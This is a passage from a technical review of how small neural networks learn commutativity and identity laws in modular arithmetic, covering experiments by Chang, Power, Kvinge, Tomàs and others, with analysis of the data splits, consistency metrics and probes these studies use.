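At K = 3,000 and n = 7, the network answered every training equation correctly but still did poorly on the commutativity tests for both + and ⊕. Every test equation has a rearranged copy in training, so a network that ignored order and had fitted the training set would have passed those tests perfectly. At this scale, then, the network was still memorizing different arrangements as different expressions. It treated them alike only after training on many more examples. This is good evidence that its disregard for order under these operators came from the training data rather than from its architecture or position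 embeddings.

The ranking also differs from what Power and colleagues found with two operands, where symmetric operations tended to need less data. The difference probably comes from the specific operators rather than the algebraic laws they obey. For ▷, the network only has to copy the last operand, but for ⊕ it has to recognize a collection of six numbers in an order it has never seen and recall an arbitrary result.

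Chang and colleagues point out that the commutativity equations in training are far fewer than the possible arrangements. This argument is much stronger for n = 13 than for n = 7. There are 12⁶ = 2,985,984 ways to write six non-zero numbers mod 13, and 20,000 equations cover less than 1% of them. There are only 46,656 ways mod 7, so 10,000 to 20,000 equations would cover about 21% to 43% of them if none repeats.

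### What depends on the operator token

Suppose the network sees the numbers 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6 in an order that is new to it. If the token between them is ⊕, it gives the answer it learned for another order, and if the token is ⊖, it gives the answer for this order. The operands are the same, so the operator token must determine whether their order affects the answer. Success on ⊕ rules out memorized equations and arithmetic, and success on ⊖ rules out the possibility that the network ignores order for every operator. Of the four explanations of a symmetric answer set out earlier, this leaves only a rule specific to the operator, at least for ⊕.

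The conclusion is less certain for +, because a network could answer those tests by adding. Chang and colleagues found that accuracy on + was no higher than on ⊕, and they infer that the network did not calculate sums. This is plausible, because a network that could add would have had an advantage on +. But they also take the result as evidence that language models cannot learn to calculate unless the input states the numerical values explicitly. This goes too far, because the networks of Nanda and colleagues also received arbitrary tokens and learned to add mod 113.

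The data may explain the difference. In the experiment of Chang and colleagues, the training set contains the answer to every test sum under another arrangement, so the network can succeed without learning to add. A more direct test would withhold every arrangement of some multisets from training. On those multisets, a network that adds would still answer + correctly but do no better than guessing on ⊕.

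Chang and colleagues also looked for commutativity and identity in the network's hidden states (the vectors inside it). For commutativity, they ran different arrangements of the same operands through the network and summed the standard deviations of the hidden states over all dimensions. They then subtracted the sum for each non-commutative operator from the sum for +. The difference became more negative as the training set grew, so the hidden states varied less under + than under ⊖, ◁ or ▷, by a growing margin. For identity, they measured the distance between the hidden states with and without 0, and found the same trend.

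These measurements fit the conclusion but add little support for it. Reordering a sum doesn't change its answer, whereas under ▷ the answer changes with the last operand. The vectors that determine the network's answer must therefore vary more under ▷, even if the network handles + by simply adding, with no rule about order. A better baseline for + would be pairs of sums with different operands but the same result, a comparison that Kvinge and colleagues make in their own networks.

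The experiment doesn't show how the operator token affects the answer. In the weights that Chang and colleagues construct for their proof, the "+" token removes the position information before the answer is computed. But a network could give the same answers by computing both an order-free summary of the operands and order-dependent features for every expression, then using the operator token only at the end to select between them.

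### Addition and subtraction in one network

A second line of work studies small transformers that learn both a commutative and a non-commutative operator. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 networks on ordinary addition and subtraction of multi-digit whole numbers, using one token per digit. Half of these networks learned both operations. The best got fewer than ten questions in a million wrong. They cannot have memorized the answers, because five-digit addition alone has 10¹⁰ possible questions.

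Subtraction is an unusual control in this format because the answer starts with its sign. Swapping the operands of 325 − 129 = +196 gives −196, so only the sign changes. A network that ignores operand order could therefore get every digit right and only the sign wrong. But if the network processes the digits in pairs, it must determine which number is larger before it can compute any digit of the answer. For the digits 2 and 9, ignoring any carry or borrow from lower digits, the answer digit is 1 in an addition (2 + 9 = 11), 3 in a subtraction with a positive answer (12 − 9) and 7 in one with a negative answer (9 − 2).

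Quirke and colleagues found that individual components often compute all three of these at once, and that the network then selects one using the operator token and the sign. They saw this both in networks that learned the two operations from scratch and in networks that started from the weights of a trained addition network. In one of the networks that started from addition weights, additions used 88% of the 48 inherited components, subtractions with a positive answer used 83%, and subtractions with a negative answer used 60%.

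They also used activation patching to test how networks select the operation. In one network, replacing the whole internal state that determines the operation made subtraction problems produce the correct digit for addition in 96% of cases. No change along a single direction in the network's activations had this effect.

This makes the second possibility for Chang and colleagues' network more credible, that the operator token selects among results computed in parallel. It does not show that Quirke and colleagues' networks have a rule about commutativity. Those networks calculate their answers, so a + b and b + a agree because both are correct. Quirke and colleagues had no operator like ⊕ that would distinguish using a rule from calculating.

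### What the experiment leaves open

To succeed on ⊕, the network must recognize a multiset and recall the result stored for it. Six non-zero numbers can form 462 multisets mod 7 and 12,376 mod 13, so the network may have learned a code for each expression that ignores operand order, along with a look-up table of results. This could fairly be called knowledge of commutativity, since the code works for arrangements absent from training. How far it extends is unknown, because the training and test expressions have only five or six operands. The experiment never tests the law in its basic form, a ⊕ b = b ⊕ a.

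The identity result has a similar limitation. The base equation is always in the training set, so the network only has to recognize a familiar expression with 0 added and never has to apply the law to an unfamiliar number. Kvinge and colleagues gave that harder task to networks trained on a single operation, and none could reliably combine the identity with an element absent from training.

The split also does not fully separate the two laws. In the sample data, the training set contains 0 + 1 + 4 + 6 + 5 + 2 = 4 and the test set contains 0 + 6 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 4 = 4, which has the same operands in a different order. A network that ignores order could answer the second equation from the first without using the identity law. But this is unlikely to explain the result, because the network passed the identity tests at about K = 1,000, well before it could reliably match rearranged sums.

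The list of operators is short, and the three controls are easy to compute. Two depend on a single operand, and ⊖ depends only on comparisons between neighbouring operands. ⊕ and ⊖ also each have their own set of answer tokens, so the network can use the operator to identify which kind of answer to give. The weighted sum a₁ + 2a₂ + 3a₃ + … mod n would be a more demanding control because it depends on every operand and its position, and its answers use the same tokens as ordinary addition.

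Most importantly, Chang and colleagues did not hold out any operator. The training data include many examples of both laws for both + and ⊕, so the network may have learned how each operator behaves separately, without a general notion of commutativity. Testing an unseen operator would not settle this, because the network would have no information about whether that operator is commutative. A fairer test would add a third commutative operator after training and show only a few of its multisets in more than one order. If the network then applied commutativity to the remaining multisets after far fewer examples than it needed for + and ⊕, it would have reused something general.

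No published work seems to replicate or criticize the experiment, and Kvinge and colleagues, who test for the same two laws, do not cite it. Each token in the experiment keeps the same meaning throughout, so the network can store what it learns about an operator or a number in that token's embedding. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) remove this option for the operands in *In-Context Algebra* by changing which element each token stands for from one sequence to the next.

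## How the choice of training equations affects what is learned

Power and colleagues measured how much of an operation table a transformer needs before it can fill in the rest. For a range of operations mod 97, they varied the fraction of equations in the training set and recorded the best test accuracy within 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. The symmetric operations x + y, xy, x² + y² and x² + xy + y² tended to need less data than similar operations in which order matters, such as x − y, x/y and x² + xy + y² + x. The best comparison is between x² + xy + y² and x² + xy + y² + x, because neither is associative or has an identity, and only the first is commutative.

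Some commutative operations are hard to learn, though. Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, also trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic mod 97. Their networks generalized on x − y from 5,000 of the 9,409 equations, but on the commutative operation x² + xy + y² they failed with 8,000 and needed 9,000.

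Power and colleagues suspected that symmetric operations have an advantage partly because a transformer can easily ignore its position embeddings. A relabelling argument supports this. Since x − y equals x + (−y), the subtraction table is the addition table with its columns in a different order. For a perceptron that has a separate input for each number in each place, subtraction must therefore be exactly as easy to learn as addition on average, if the initial weights and training equations are random. This doesn't hold for a transformer, because it uses the same token embeddings in both places. It can ignore positions when learning addition, but to learn subtraction it also has to work out which tokens are negatives of each other.

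### Varying the laws separately

Addition and subtraction differ in several laws at once. *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2026) varied the laws more systematically. Its elements are the 49 pairs of numbers mod 7, so each multiplication table has 2,401 products. Addition of pairs stays the same, while the multiplication changes but always distributes over addition. One example is complex multiplication mod 7, with (a, b) standing for a + bi. Because of distributivity, the four products of the basis elements (1, 0) and (0, 1) determine the whole table. These products contain eight numbers mod 7, so there are 7⁸ = 5,764,801 possible multiplications.

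Notsawo and colleagues sorted all of them by three laws and reported these counts:

| Associative | Commutative | Has an identity | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 996 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1,741 |
| Yes | No | No | 96 |
| No | Yes | No | 114,912 |
| No | No | No | 5,647,056 |

They drew ten multiplications from each category and trained a perceptron on 20% to 90% of each table, with two runs per setting. The perceptron, which takes the concatenated operand embeddings as input, generalized soonest and with the lowest test loss on the multiplications labelled associative, commutative and without an identity. The associative but non-commutative ones came second, and the other three categories hardly differed.

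Notsawo and colleagues explain the result in terms of matrix representations. A network can solve the task by assigning a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their product. If there is an identity element, its matrix must be the identity matrix, which leaves fewer solutions for training to find.

However, the counts for the identity appear to be wrong. A multiplication with an identity is determined by which of the 48 non-zero elements is the identity and which of the 49 elements is the square of a second basis element. That gives 48 × 49 = 2,352 multiplications, all associative and commutative, but the table has only 996. So at least 1,356 of the 1,741 in the second row must have an identity after all. In the other 385, every product is a multiple of one fixed element, so there are at most seven possible answers instead of 49. A random sample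 of ten from this row would include about two of these easy cases, which may be enough to explain the row's lead. Notsawo and colleagues themselves found that networks generalize sooner when the products span fewer dimensions.

The third row is also unusual, because all 96 of its multiplications have the form x·y = f(x)y or x·y = f(y)x, where f maps each element to a single number mod 7. The network only has to copy one operand and scale it. The two non-associative categories are therefore the fairest test of commutativity, and their results barely differed. Commutativity alone seems to make little difference for a perceptron that receives its operands side by side. The comparison involves no transformers, so it doesn't test what Power and colleagues proposed about position embeddings.

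### How often a test equation has its mirror image in training

When the operation is commutative, a random split lets a network answer some test equations from their trained mirror images. The expected share of such equations is easy to calculate. Suppose that the table has n² equations and that a random fraction f of them are in training. A test equation lies off the diagonal with probability (n − 1)/n. If it does, its mirror image is one of the n² − 1 other equations, of which fn² are in training. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the expected share of test equations with a trained mirror image:

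f × n/(n + 1)

This is only slightly less than f for a table of any size. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) reports the counts for addition mod 61 with 33% of the table in training. The formula predicts 809 of the 2,494 test equations, and the actual count ranged from 798 to 827 across the ten runs.

The same split determines how many mirrored pairs contribute at least one equation to training:

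| Fraction in training | Both orders in training | One order in each set | Both orders in test | At least one order in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 42% | 49% | 51% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 64% | 32% | 4% | 96% |

Randomly splitting the addition table inflates test accuracy because many test equations are training equations with the operands swapped. With half of the table mod 97 in training, a network that memorizes and ignores order gets about 49.5% of the test equations right, compared with about 1% for random guessing. With 80% in training, it gets about 79%. A high score on a random split is therefore weak evidence that a network can add, unless the score is well above these figures.

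The last column of the table suggests why ignoring order might save data. If a network treats a + b and b + a as the same problem, training on 30% of the addition table gives it the answers to about 51% of the mirrored pairs. It still has to generalize to the rest, but it starts with much more information than a network that treats the two orders as unrelated.

One remedy is to measure accuracy separately on test equations with and without a trained mirror image, as *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* does. Another is to keep both equations of each mirrored pair in the same set, which the same paper does in a split with 55% of the table in training. That split can be compared fairly with the random split at 33%, which also puts at least one equation from about 55% of the pairs in training, so both training sets contain nearly the same number of distinct sums. Chang and colleagues, by contrast,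 deliberately create the overlap in their five-operator data set to test whether a network reuses answers.

### Removing the mirror images

Salah and Yevick (2024) removed the overlap by deleting one equation from each mirrored pair in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*. They trained a small perceptron on addition mod 53, with a separate input for each number in each position. The network grokked when trained on half of the full table. When they kept only the equations i + j with j ≥ i and trained on half of those, test accuracy peaked at 85%. A different activation function or an extra layer gave similar results.

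The network cannot have reached 85% accuracy by reusing mirror images, because the table contained none, so it must have learned a good deal about addition itself. But deleting the mirror images also cut the table from 2,809 equations to 1,431, so accuracy may have dropped because there was less data. To check this, Salah and Yevick raised the modulus to 75, which gives 2,850 equations with one order per pair. Accuracy rose substantially but did not reach 100%. At modulus 53, the network generalized when they put 80% of the reduced table in the training set.

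If a + b and b + a count as one sum, half of the full table mod 53 covers about 1,060 distinct sums. Half of the reduced table covers about 715, and 80% of it covers about 1,145. The network succeeded with 1,060 and 1,145 sums but fell short with 715, which suggests that the missing sums did more harm than the missing mirror images.

The reduced table also gives some of the perceptron's inputs almost no training. With j ≥ i, 0 comes first in 53 equations but second in only one, and the reverse is true of 52. Choosing the order at random for each pair would avoid this. Salah and Yevick did not report how their network did on the deleted equations. That would have tested commutativity directly, since the perceptron has no built-in reason to treat 3 + 40 and 40 + 3 alike.

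They also removed more of the table's regularity by leaving out every pair whose operands differ by 1, 2, 5 or 8. This did not affect grokking on the full table. With only one order per pair, the network no longer grokked when trained on half of the data, though it reached 98.4% accuracy when trained on 80%.

### Adding the mirror images

Park and colleagues did the opposite. Whenever a training batch contained a∘b, they added b∘a with the same answer. They counted a network as having grokked if its test accuracy passed 99% within 100,000 steps. These are some of their results, with the final accuracy in brackets where a network failed:

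| Operation mod 97 | Training equations | Steps without mirror images | Steps with mirror images |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 5,000 | 27,167 | 10,171 |
| x + y | 4,000 | 15,359 | 31,699 |
| x + y | 3,000 | Failed (33.5%) | Failed (53.1%) |
| xy | 5,000 | 32,839 | 7,419 |
| xy | 4,000 | Failed (59.9%) | 31,419 |
| xy | 3,000 | Failed (35.3%) | Failed (54.2%) |
| x² + xy + y² | 9,000 | 1,859 | 2,989 |
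| x² + xy + y² | 8,000 | Failed (97.4%) | Failed (97.3%) |

Across five operations, each tested at three training sizes, the added equations made grokking faster or possible in eight of 15 cases and slower in three. In the other four, the network failed to grok with or without them. The individual step counts are noisy. For x + y with 5,000 equations and no mirror images, the standard deviation was 28,853 steps, larger than the average.

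Still, the overall improvement counts against a simple version of the conjecture about position embeddings. If these transformers had ignored order from the start, they would have learned nothing from b∘a that they couldn't learn from a∘b. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, report a similar speed-up from penalizing unequal outputs for a + b and b + a. That penalty would also have no effect on a network that ignored order.

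Mirror images help less than new equations, however. Adding the mirror images of 3,000 random equations produces a training set of about 5,000, because some of them are already there. For both x + y and xy, networks failed with this enlarged set but succeeded with 5,000 equations drawn at random. The random set contains at least one equation from about 78% of the mirrored pairs, compared with about 54% for the enlarged set.

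The failed runs also show that accuracy on a random split can be misleading. With 3,000 of the 9,409 equations in training, about 31.6% of the test equations have their mirror image in the training set. The network that trained on x + y without added equations ended at 33.5% test accuracy, so it may have done little more than memorize the training equations and reuse their answers for the mirror images.

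This kind of augmentation requires the researcher to know in advance that the operation is commutative. For subtraction, it would add a wrong answer for every pair of distinct numbers.

### A training set that is too symmetric

Mirror images can also do harm, though the evidence comes from kernel machines. These predict the answer to a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, and they are not neural networks. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) used a kernel machine that adjusts its measure of similarity as it learns.

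For addition mod 61, the input is a list of 122 numbers, all zero except for a one that marks the first operand and a one that marks the second. A matrix M determines how much each direction in this space counts towards similarity. At first all directions count equally, so two equations are similar only to the extent that they share an operand in the same place. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

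1. It fits a weighted sum of similarities that reproduces every training answer exactly.
2. It measures how strongly the predictions change along each input direction, averaged over the training set, and uses the square root of the resulting matrix as the new M.

Training on a random half of the table with this procedure gives 100% test accuracy. Tomàs and colleagues then trained a model the same way on every equation except the 61 on the diagonal, where both operands are the same. The model got none of the diagonal equations right, even though it had trained on over 98% of the table.

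Moving one random equation from the training set to the test set raised test accuracy to 98% with a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off exponentially with squared distance. With a quadratic kernel, accuracy reached 62% after 100 moves and 91% after 200. But in the results shown for addition mod 53, moving equations in mirrored pairs left accuracy near zero with both kernels, regardless of the number of pairs. Putting some of the diagonal equations back into training did not help either. The machine got the last equation wrong even when the other 3,720 equations mod 61 were in training.

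Tomàs and colleagues explain this by the symmetries of addition. Replacing (a, b) with (b − k, a + k) keeps the sum the same for any fixed k. They call each such replacement a reflection, and the reflection with k = 0 swaps the operands. Exactly one reflection, k = b − a, leaves a given equation unchanged, and each of the others pairs it with a different equation. The swap leaves only the diagonal equations unchanged.

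Without the diagonal, the training set consists entirely of complete mirrored pairs. The matrix M then encodes little besides the swap, so the machine can only carry an answer over from a + b to b + a. This doesn't help with a + a, which is its own mirror image and so has no partner in training. If one random equation is moved out of the training set, its mirror image loses its partner. The swap then no longer maps the training set onto itself, and M encodes the wider structure of addition. Moving out a whole pair leaves the symmetry intact. The same reasoning applies when only one equation is missing, because there is always one reflection that leaves that equation unchanged and either pairs up the others or leaves them unchanged too.

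In a further experiment, Tomàs and colleagues started training from the M that encodes the swap, using a random half of the table mod 29. The machine memorized the training set and got a test equation right if and only if its mirror image was in training. It had learned commutativity and nothing else about addition, and by the formula above it would score about 48% on an average split. When they started from an M that encodes the reflection with k = 10, the machine instead got (a, b) right exactly when (b − 10, a + 10) was in training, a kind of reuse that a check for mirrored pairs alone would miss.

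Division mod 53 is not commutative, but it has the same problem because its equations also form pairs with equal answers, a/b and (1/b)/(1/a). The problem depends on whether the training set consists of complete pairs under any symmetry of the operation, not only swapping the operands.

The explanation is not a proof, because a machine that adds correctly also gives a + b and b + a the same answer. A symmetric training set therefore does not rule out a correct answer on the diagonal. Tomàs and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry of the data is only part of the explanation. When they start from an M that encodes a different reflection and train on the same symmetric set, the machine gets the entire diagonal right.

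The drop to exactly 0% is also less dramatic than it looks, because the 61 diagonal equations are in effect a single test question. Adding the same number c to both operands turns one diagonal equation into another and raises the answer by 2c. It also maps the rest of the table onto itself, and the algorithm has no random starting weights to disturb this symmetry. The machine must therefore get all 61 right or all 61 wrong.

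A transformer, however, starts from random weights, which break these symmetries before training begins. Tomàs and colleagues trained no networks, and they note that other models may behave differently on the same splits. Training a transformer on everything except the diagonal would be a simple test of this.

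## Testing predictions and activations for commutativity and identity

The choice of training equations limits what a network can learn about mirrored pairs such as a∘b and b∘a. After training, a researcher can test the network by comparing its answers to the two expressions, or the activations behind those answers. Kvinge and colleagues assembled such tests for networks that learn a single group operation. They looked for three concepts that are not labeled in the training data: commutativity, the identity element and subgroups. A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group under the same operation, such as the even numbers in addition mod 100.

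They trained perceptrons and transformers on 15 groups, of which only the seven cyclic groups (Cn, or addition mod n) are commutative. The commutativity results they plot come from five transformers trained on C100 from different initial weights. Each has four attention layers and four feed-forward layers, uses vectors of 1,000 numbers, and was trained on 80% of the group's 10,000 equations.

### Agreement between mirrored pairs

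Write f(a, b) for the network's answer to a∘b, and let S be the set of mirrored pairs whose two equations are both in the test set. Symmetric consistency is the share of these pairs with matching answers, right or wrong:

(number of pairs in S with f(a, b) = f(b, a)) / (number of pairs in S)

For C100, S contains about 198 of the 4,950 mirrored pairs. The training data included neither equation from these pairs, so the network cannot make the two agree by reusing an answer from training.

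Higher accuracy alone raises symmetric consistency, so the control is equal-value consistency, the share of matching answers among pairs of equations that share only their correct result, such as 10 + 30 and 15 + 25. Suppose a network is right half the time and its errors are unrelated. It then answers both equations in a pair correctly 25% of the time and almost never gives both the same wrong answer, so equal-value consistency is about 25%. If the network's symmetric consistency is much higher than that, accuracy does not explain the difference.

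In another version of the test, the researchers choose an element g′, remove every equation with g′ as an operand from training, and measure how often f(g′, g) = f(g, g′). The network cannot learn what the token g′ stands for from this training data, so matching outputs can't be explained by it having learned the correct answers.

Three imaginary networks show what each measure can detect. The figures are for C100 and leave out equations in which both operands are the same:

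| Network | Symmetric consistency | Equal-value consistency | Symmetric consistency with g′ withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every test equation, guesses on g′ | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Order-blind, guesses on pairs it has not seen | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Guesses every answer independently | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the first few epochs, the real networks scored high on all three measures, because a barely trained network tends to give the same wrong answer to every input. Symmetric and equal-value consistency then fell, but symmetric consistency fell much less and recovered sooner. Both ended near 100%. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the network may match mirrored pairs through a separate mechanism, which they would count as a concept of commutativity.

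The mid-training gap is evidence that the network learned commutativity, since accuracy alone cannot produce it. But a mirrored pair, such as a + b and b + a, also shares both token embeddings, while two equations with the same result usually share neither. A network that makes little use of position would therefore tend to give matching answers to mirrored pairs whatever the operator. D50, another group in the study, would be a good control. It is the symmetry group of a regular 50-sided polygon and has 100 elements, like C100, but 72% of its ordered pairs do not commute. If networks trained on D50 also gave matching answers to both orders of these pairs for part of training, the gap in C100 would reflect weak use of position rather than learned commutativity. Kvinge and colleagues report the commutativity tests only for cyclic groups.

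With g′ withheld, symmetric consistency fell and did not recover, though it stayed above the 1% expected from independent guesses. A network that always ignored operand order would have scored 100%, so these networks did not always ignore it, but they may have done so for the operands they had trained on.

The 1% baseline is probably too low. If the formula includes g′∘g′, which is the same in either order, the baseline rises to about 2%. A network may also give some answers more often than others on unfamiliar input. If it chose among only ten answers, independent guesses would agree 10% of the time. Comparing f(g′, g) with f(h, g′) for unrelated g and h would measure this effect.

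### Similar activations

Commutativity might also show up inside the network, as similar activations for a∘b and b∘a. Kvinge and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. If v(a, b) is the activation vector at some layer, the measure is the average over S of

cos(v(a, b), v(b, a))

On average, the mirrored pairs were more similar to each other than equations with equal results were. The researchers had used the same test on large language models before.

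This is weaker evidence than the consistency scores, because the architecture alone can produce it. Attention in a freshly initialized network is close to uniform, and exactly uniform attention ignores operand order, leaving aside normalization. If attention were exactly uniform, the cosine similarity at the equals sign after the first attention layer would be 1 before training, even for subtraction. Equations such as 10 + 30 and 15 + 25 share no operands, so the architecture doesn't make their activations similar in a comparable way. Including a non-commutative operation as a control is even more important for this test than for the consistency scores.

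Kvinge and colleagues call each of the three tests relatively weak evidence. They say the tests together suggest that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one.

### The identity element

Kvinge and colleagues tracked accuracy on test equations of the form g∘e and e∘g, where e is the identity element. If this accuracy had jumped before overall accuracy did, it would have suggested that the network had learned a special rule for e, which is to copy the other operand. They found no such jump in any of their experiments.

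The test is not very sensitive for C100, because only 199 of the 10,000 equations contain the identity and only about 40 of those are in the test set. A separate rule for the identity would also be of little use to the network, because it would apply to so few equations and because a network that can add can work out 37 + 0 in the same way as 37 + 5.

The harder version of the test withholds several elements from training entirely, then checks whether the network answers g′∘e and e∘g′ with g′. No network could do this reliably. A person who understands identity elements would find the test easy, but a network of this kind could hardly have passed it, so the failure is weak evidence that the networks lack the concept.

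Each element enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one, which selects that element's embedding. If g′ is never an operand in training, its embedding keeps its random initial value, apart from any shrinkage through weight decay. The network therefore has to map an arbitrary vector to the one answer, out of 100, that is labeled g′.

We can turn this into a limit on accuracy. Suppose that the network has separate weights for input and output, that t elements never appear as operands, and that their initial embeddings are independent draws from the same distribution. Exchanging the initial embeddings of two withheld elements would not affect training at all. Averaged over random initializations, the network is therefore just as likely to answer g′₁ to g′₂∘e as it is to answer g′₁ to g′₁∘e. Let P(j) be the probability that it answers g′ⱼ, which is the same whichever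 withheld element is in the input. The average accuracy on equations of the form g′∘e is then

(P(1) + P(2) + … + P(t)) / t ≤ 1/t

because the probabilities of different answers cannot add up to more than one. The same holds for e∘g′. With ten withheld elements, the expected accuracy is at most 10%, however well the network understands the identity.

This kind of argument predates transformers. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) considers a rule that favours words made of two identical letters, such as AA. The training words include AA to XX, and the test uses the unseen letters Y and Z. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) shows that a broad class of learning algorithms, including deep feed-forward networks, cannot extend such a rule to new letters when the input is one-hot. If each letter is instead encoded as a pattern across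 several inputs, the network can partly generalize, because a new letter then uses weights that training has adjusted.

The same difference in encoding explains why other researchers reached more hopeful conclusions. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) tests whether feed-forward networks can tell if two vectors are equal when neither appeared in training. It gives explicit weights for a network with one hidden layer that solves the task. Unlike the withheld identity test, this task does not require the network to identify the input object.

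In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) prove that a sufficiently wide transformer, given enough varied data, can learn to judge relations between symbols it has never seen, such as whether two of them are the same. Copying an unseen symbol to the output is much harder. In their simplest example, the network learns to answer A with A, B with B and C with C, and then has to answer D with D. They prove that as the embedding dimension grows, the first steps of training stop improving the result on D, though they still improve it on the training symbols.

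This proof covers an attention-only network that uses the same vectors for input and output. The limit of 1/t does not rule out that such a network could, in principle, pass the identity test by copying the operand's vector to the output. Boix-Adserà and colleagues make this copying easier by adding one trainable number b to each attention head. The product of the head's value and output matrices becomes W_V W_Oᵀ + bI, where I is the identity matrix, so the head can pass on an input vector unchanged.

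Even that may not be enough if the withheld elements are also missing as answers. Kvinge and colleagues imply that they are, writing that none of these elements appear in the training set. When an element is never the right answer, training lowers its score on every input. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found this effect in ten-layer transformers trained on logic puzzles with 100 tokens held back (*To See the Unseen*). When a puzzle used one of those tokens as a variable, the network ignored it or replaced it with one from the training set.

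They also found that the output vectors of unseen tokens become almost identical. For ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ, they prove that each step multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

1 − ηλ + ηr²p

where r is the maximum length of the network's final vector and p is the highest probability the network gives to either token on a training example. Once the network has learned to avoid both tokens, p is so small that the factor drops below one and the vectors move together. Lazić and colleagues got good results on unseen tokens by freezing the embeddings at their random initial values, and better ones by also adding attention heads that copy input embeddings to the output. A transformer can therefore apply a rule to a symbol it has never seen, if its design lets it tell such symbols apart and name them.

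Failure on the withheld identity test is therefore very weak evidence about whether a network recognizes e. The network may have learned to copy the other operand and still be unable to output one whose embedding was never trained. Todd and colleagues found attention heads that recognize the identity in a different kind of task, where symbols change meaning from sequence to sequence.

A fairer test would let the network learn to output g′ without learning where g′ belongs in the operation table. For example, researchers could train one network on both addition and the operator ▷, which returns its right operand. Several elements, including g′, would appear in the ▷ examples but never in the addition examples, either as operands or as answers. If the network then answered 0 + g′ with g′, it would have to be using a rule about zero, unless it copied any element that it had never added. Testing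 5 + g′ as well would reveal such copying.

### Probing for subgroups

Kvinge and colleagues found no jump in accuracy on equations within a subgroup either, so they turned to linear probes. For a subgroup H, they trained a probe to predict from the activations whether both operands belong to H. As a control, they trained another probe for a random subset of the same size. If the network encoded only which operands it had received, the two probes should do about equally well.

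They tried this with subgroups of 50 and 20 elements in C100, the rotations in D30 and D50, and the even permutations in S5. The probes generally did substantially better on the subgroups than on random subsets, especially in later layers. The training data contained no subgroup labels, so the network had learned to represent which elements belonged to the subgroups while learning the operation.

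Part of the advantage may come from the answer itself. If both operands belong to H, so does their product, which is not true of a random subset. For example, the even numbers in C100 form a subgroup that contains half the group. If exactly one operand is even, the sum is odd, so a probe that receives only the sum can correctly reject two thirds of the pairs that are not both even. If half of the probe's examples are pairs of even numbers, it reaches 83% accuracy this way, compared with about 50% for a random subset. A look-up table that stored only answers would give the same advantage. A second control probe that receives only the correct answer would show how much of the advantage the answer doesn't explain.

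The results also varied widely between runs. Some networks predicted the operation accurately while the probe did little better than guessing. This suggests that the probe's success in other runs wasn't only due to the network having computed the answer, unless the networks where the probe failed computed it after the last probed layer. On S5, probes detected the even permutations in transformers that took more than 100 epochs to converge, but not in those that converged within 20 to 50. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that slower training, of the kind seen in grokking, leads to cleaner solutions with more algebraic structure.

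### When commutativity appears during training

Grokking gives researchers more time to see whether a network learns commutativity before it can add. Two studies examine this in one-layer transformers trained on 30% of the table for addition mod 113, but they interpret the order of events very differently.

In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang measured how often a network gave a + b and b + a the same answer, for pairs (a, b) in the training set. The network did not pass this "abelian test" until it grokked, although they had expected it to learn this simple law before the full operation.

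The mirror image of a training equation is usually a test equation, which makes the finding less surprising. For about 31% of the training equations, either the mirror image is also in training or both operands are the same. A network that has only memorized its training set therefore scores about 31% on the abelian test. To score 100%, it also has to get the other mirror images right, which are in the test set.

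An ordinary accuracy curve can also show when networks learn commutativity. About 30% of the test equations appear in the training set with their operands swapped, so if networks learned commutativity well before addition, their test accuracy would rise to about 30% and pause there.

Networks with standard attention do not seem to do this. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) trained one-layer transformers on the same task. At the lower of two learning rates, the standard networks quickly memorized the training set but stayed at chance on the test set for the first 5,000 epochs, and none grokked before epoch 32,800. So for at least the first 5,000 epochs, they could not apply a memorized answer to the same problem with its operands swapped.

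However, the order of events depends on how the network is trained. When Tan and Huang added random noise to the token embeddings during training, the network passed the abelian test right after memorizing the training set, before it could add pairs outside that set. It also generalized sooner than a network trained without noise.

They then penalized the network directly for treating a + b and b + a differently, by adding to the usual loss 100 times the squared difference between the two sets of logits on training pairs. This sped up generalization even more than noise did, and they concluded that learning commutativity explains the benefit of both methods.

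But the penalty also supplies answers to equations outside the training set. If the network has learned that 20 + 50 = 70 and must produce the same logits for 50 + 20, it has in effect received another labelled equation. This extends the training data from 30% of the table to about 51%, adding some 2,660 equations. That much extra data usually shortens grokking delays, whatever its source. Park and colleagues added mirror images directly to the training data, and these also helped less than the same number of new equations. The speed-up shows that imposing commutativity helps a network, but not that networks normally generalize by learning commutativity first.

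### Symmetry as the cause of generalization

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, make that stronger claim. They divide training into three stages:

1. **Memorization.** The network fits the training equations.
2. **Symmetry acquisition.** It comes to obey the laws of the operation, and test accuracy rises to 100%.
3. **Geometric organization.** Its embeddings collapse into fewer dimensions and, for addition, arrange the numbers in a circle.

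The laws they track for addition are commutativity and associativity. They compare the network's full probability distributions instead of only its top answers, which lets them see gradual changes. If p and q are the distributions for a + b and b + a, the violation of commutativity is

½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)], where KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

This is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For associativity, they compare predictions under the two ways of bracketing x + y + z.

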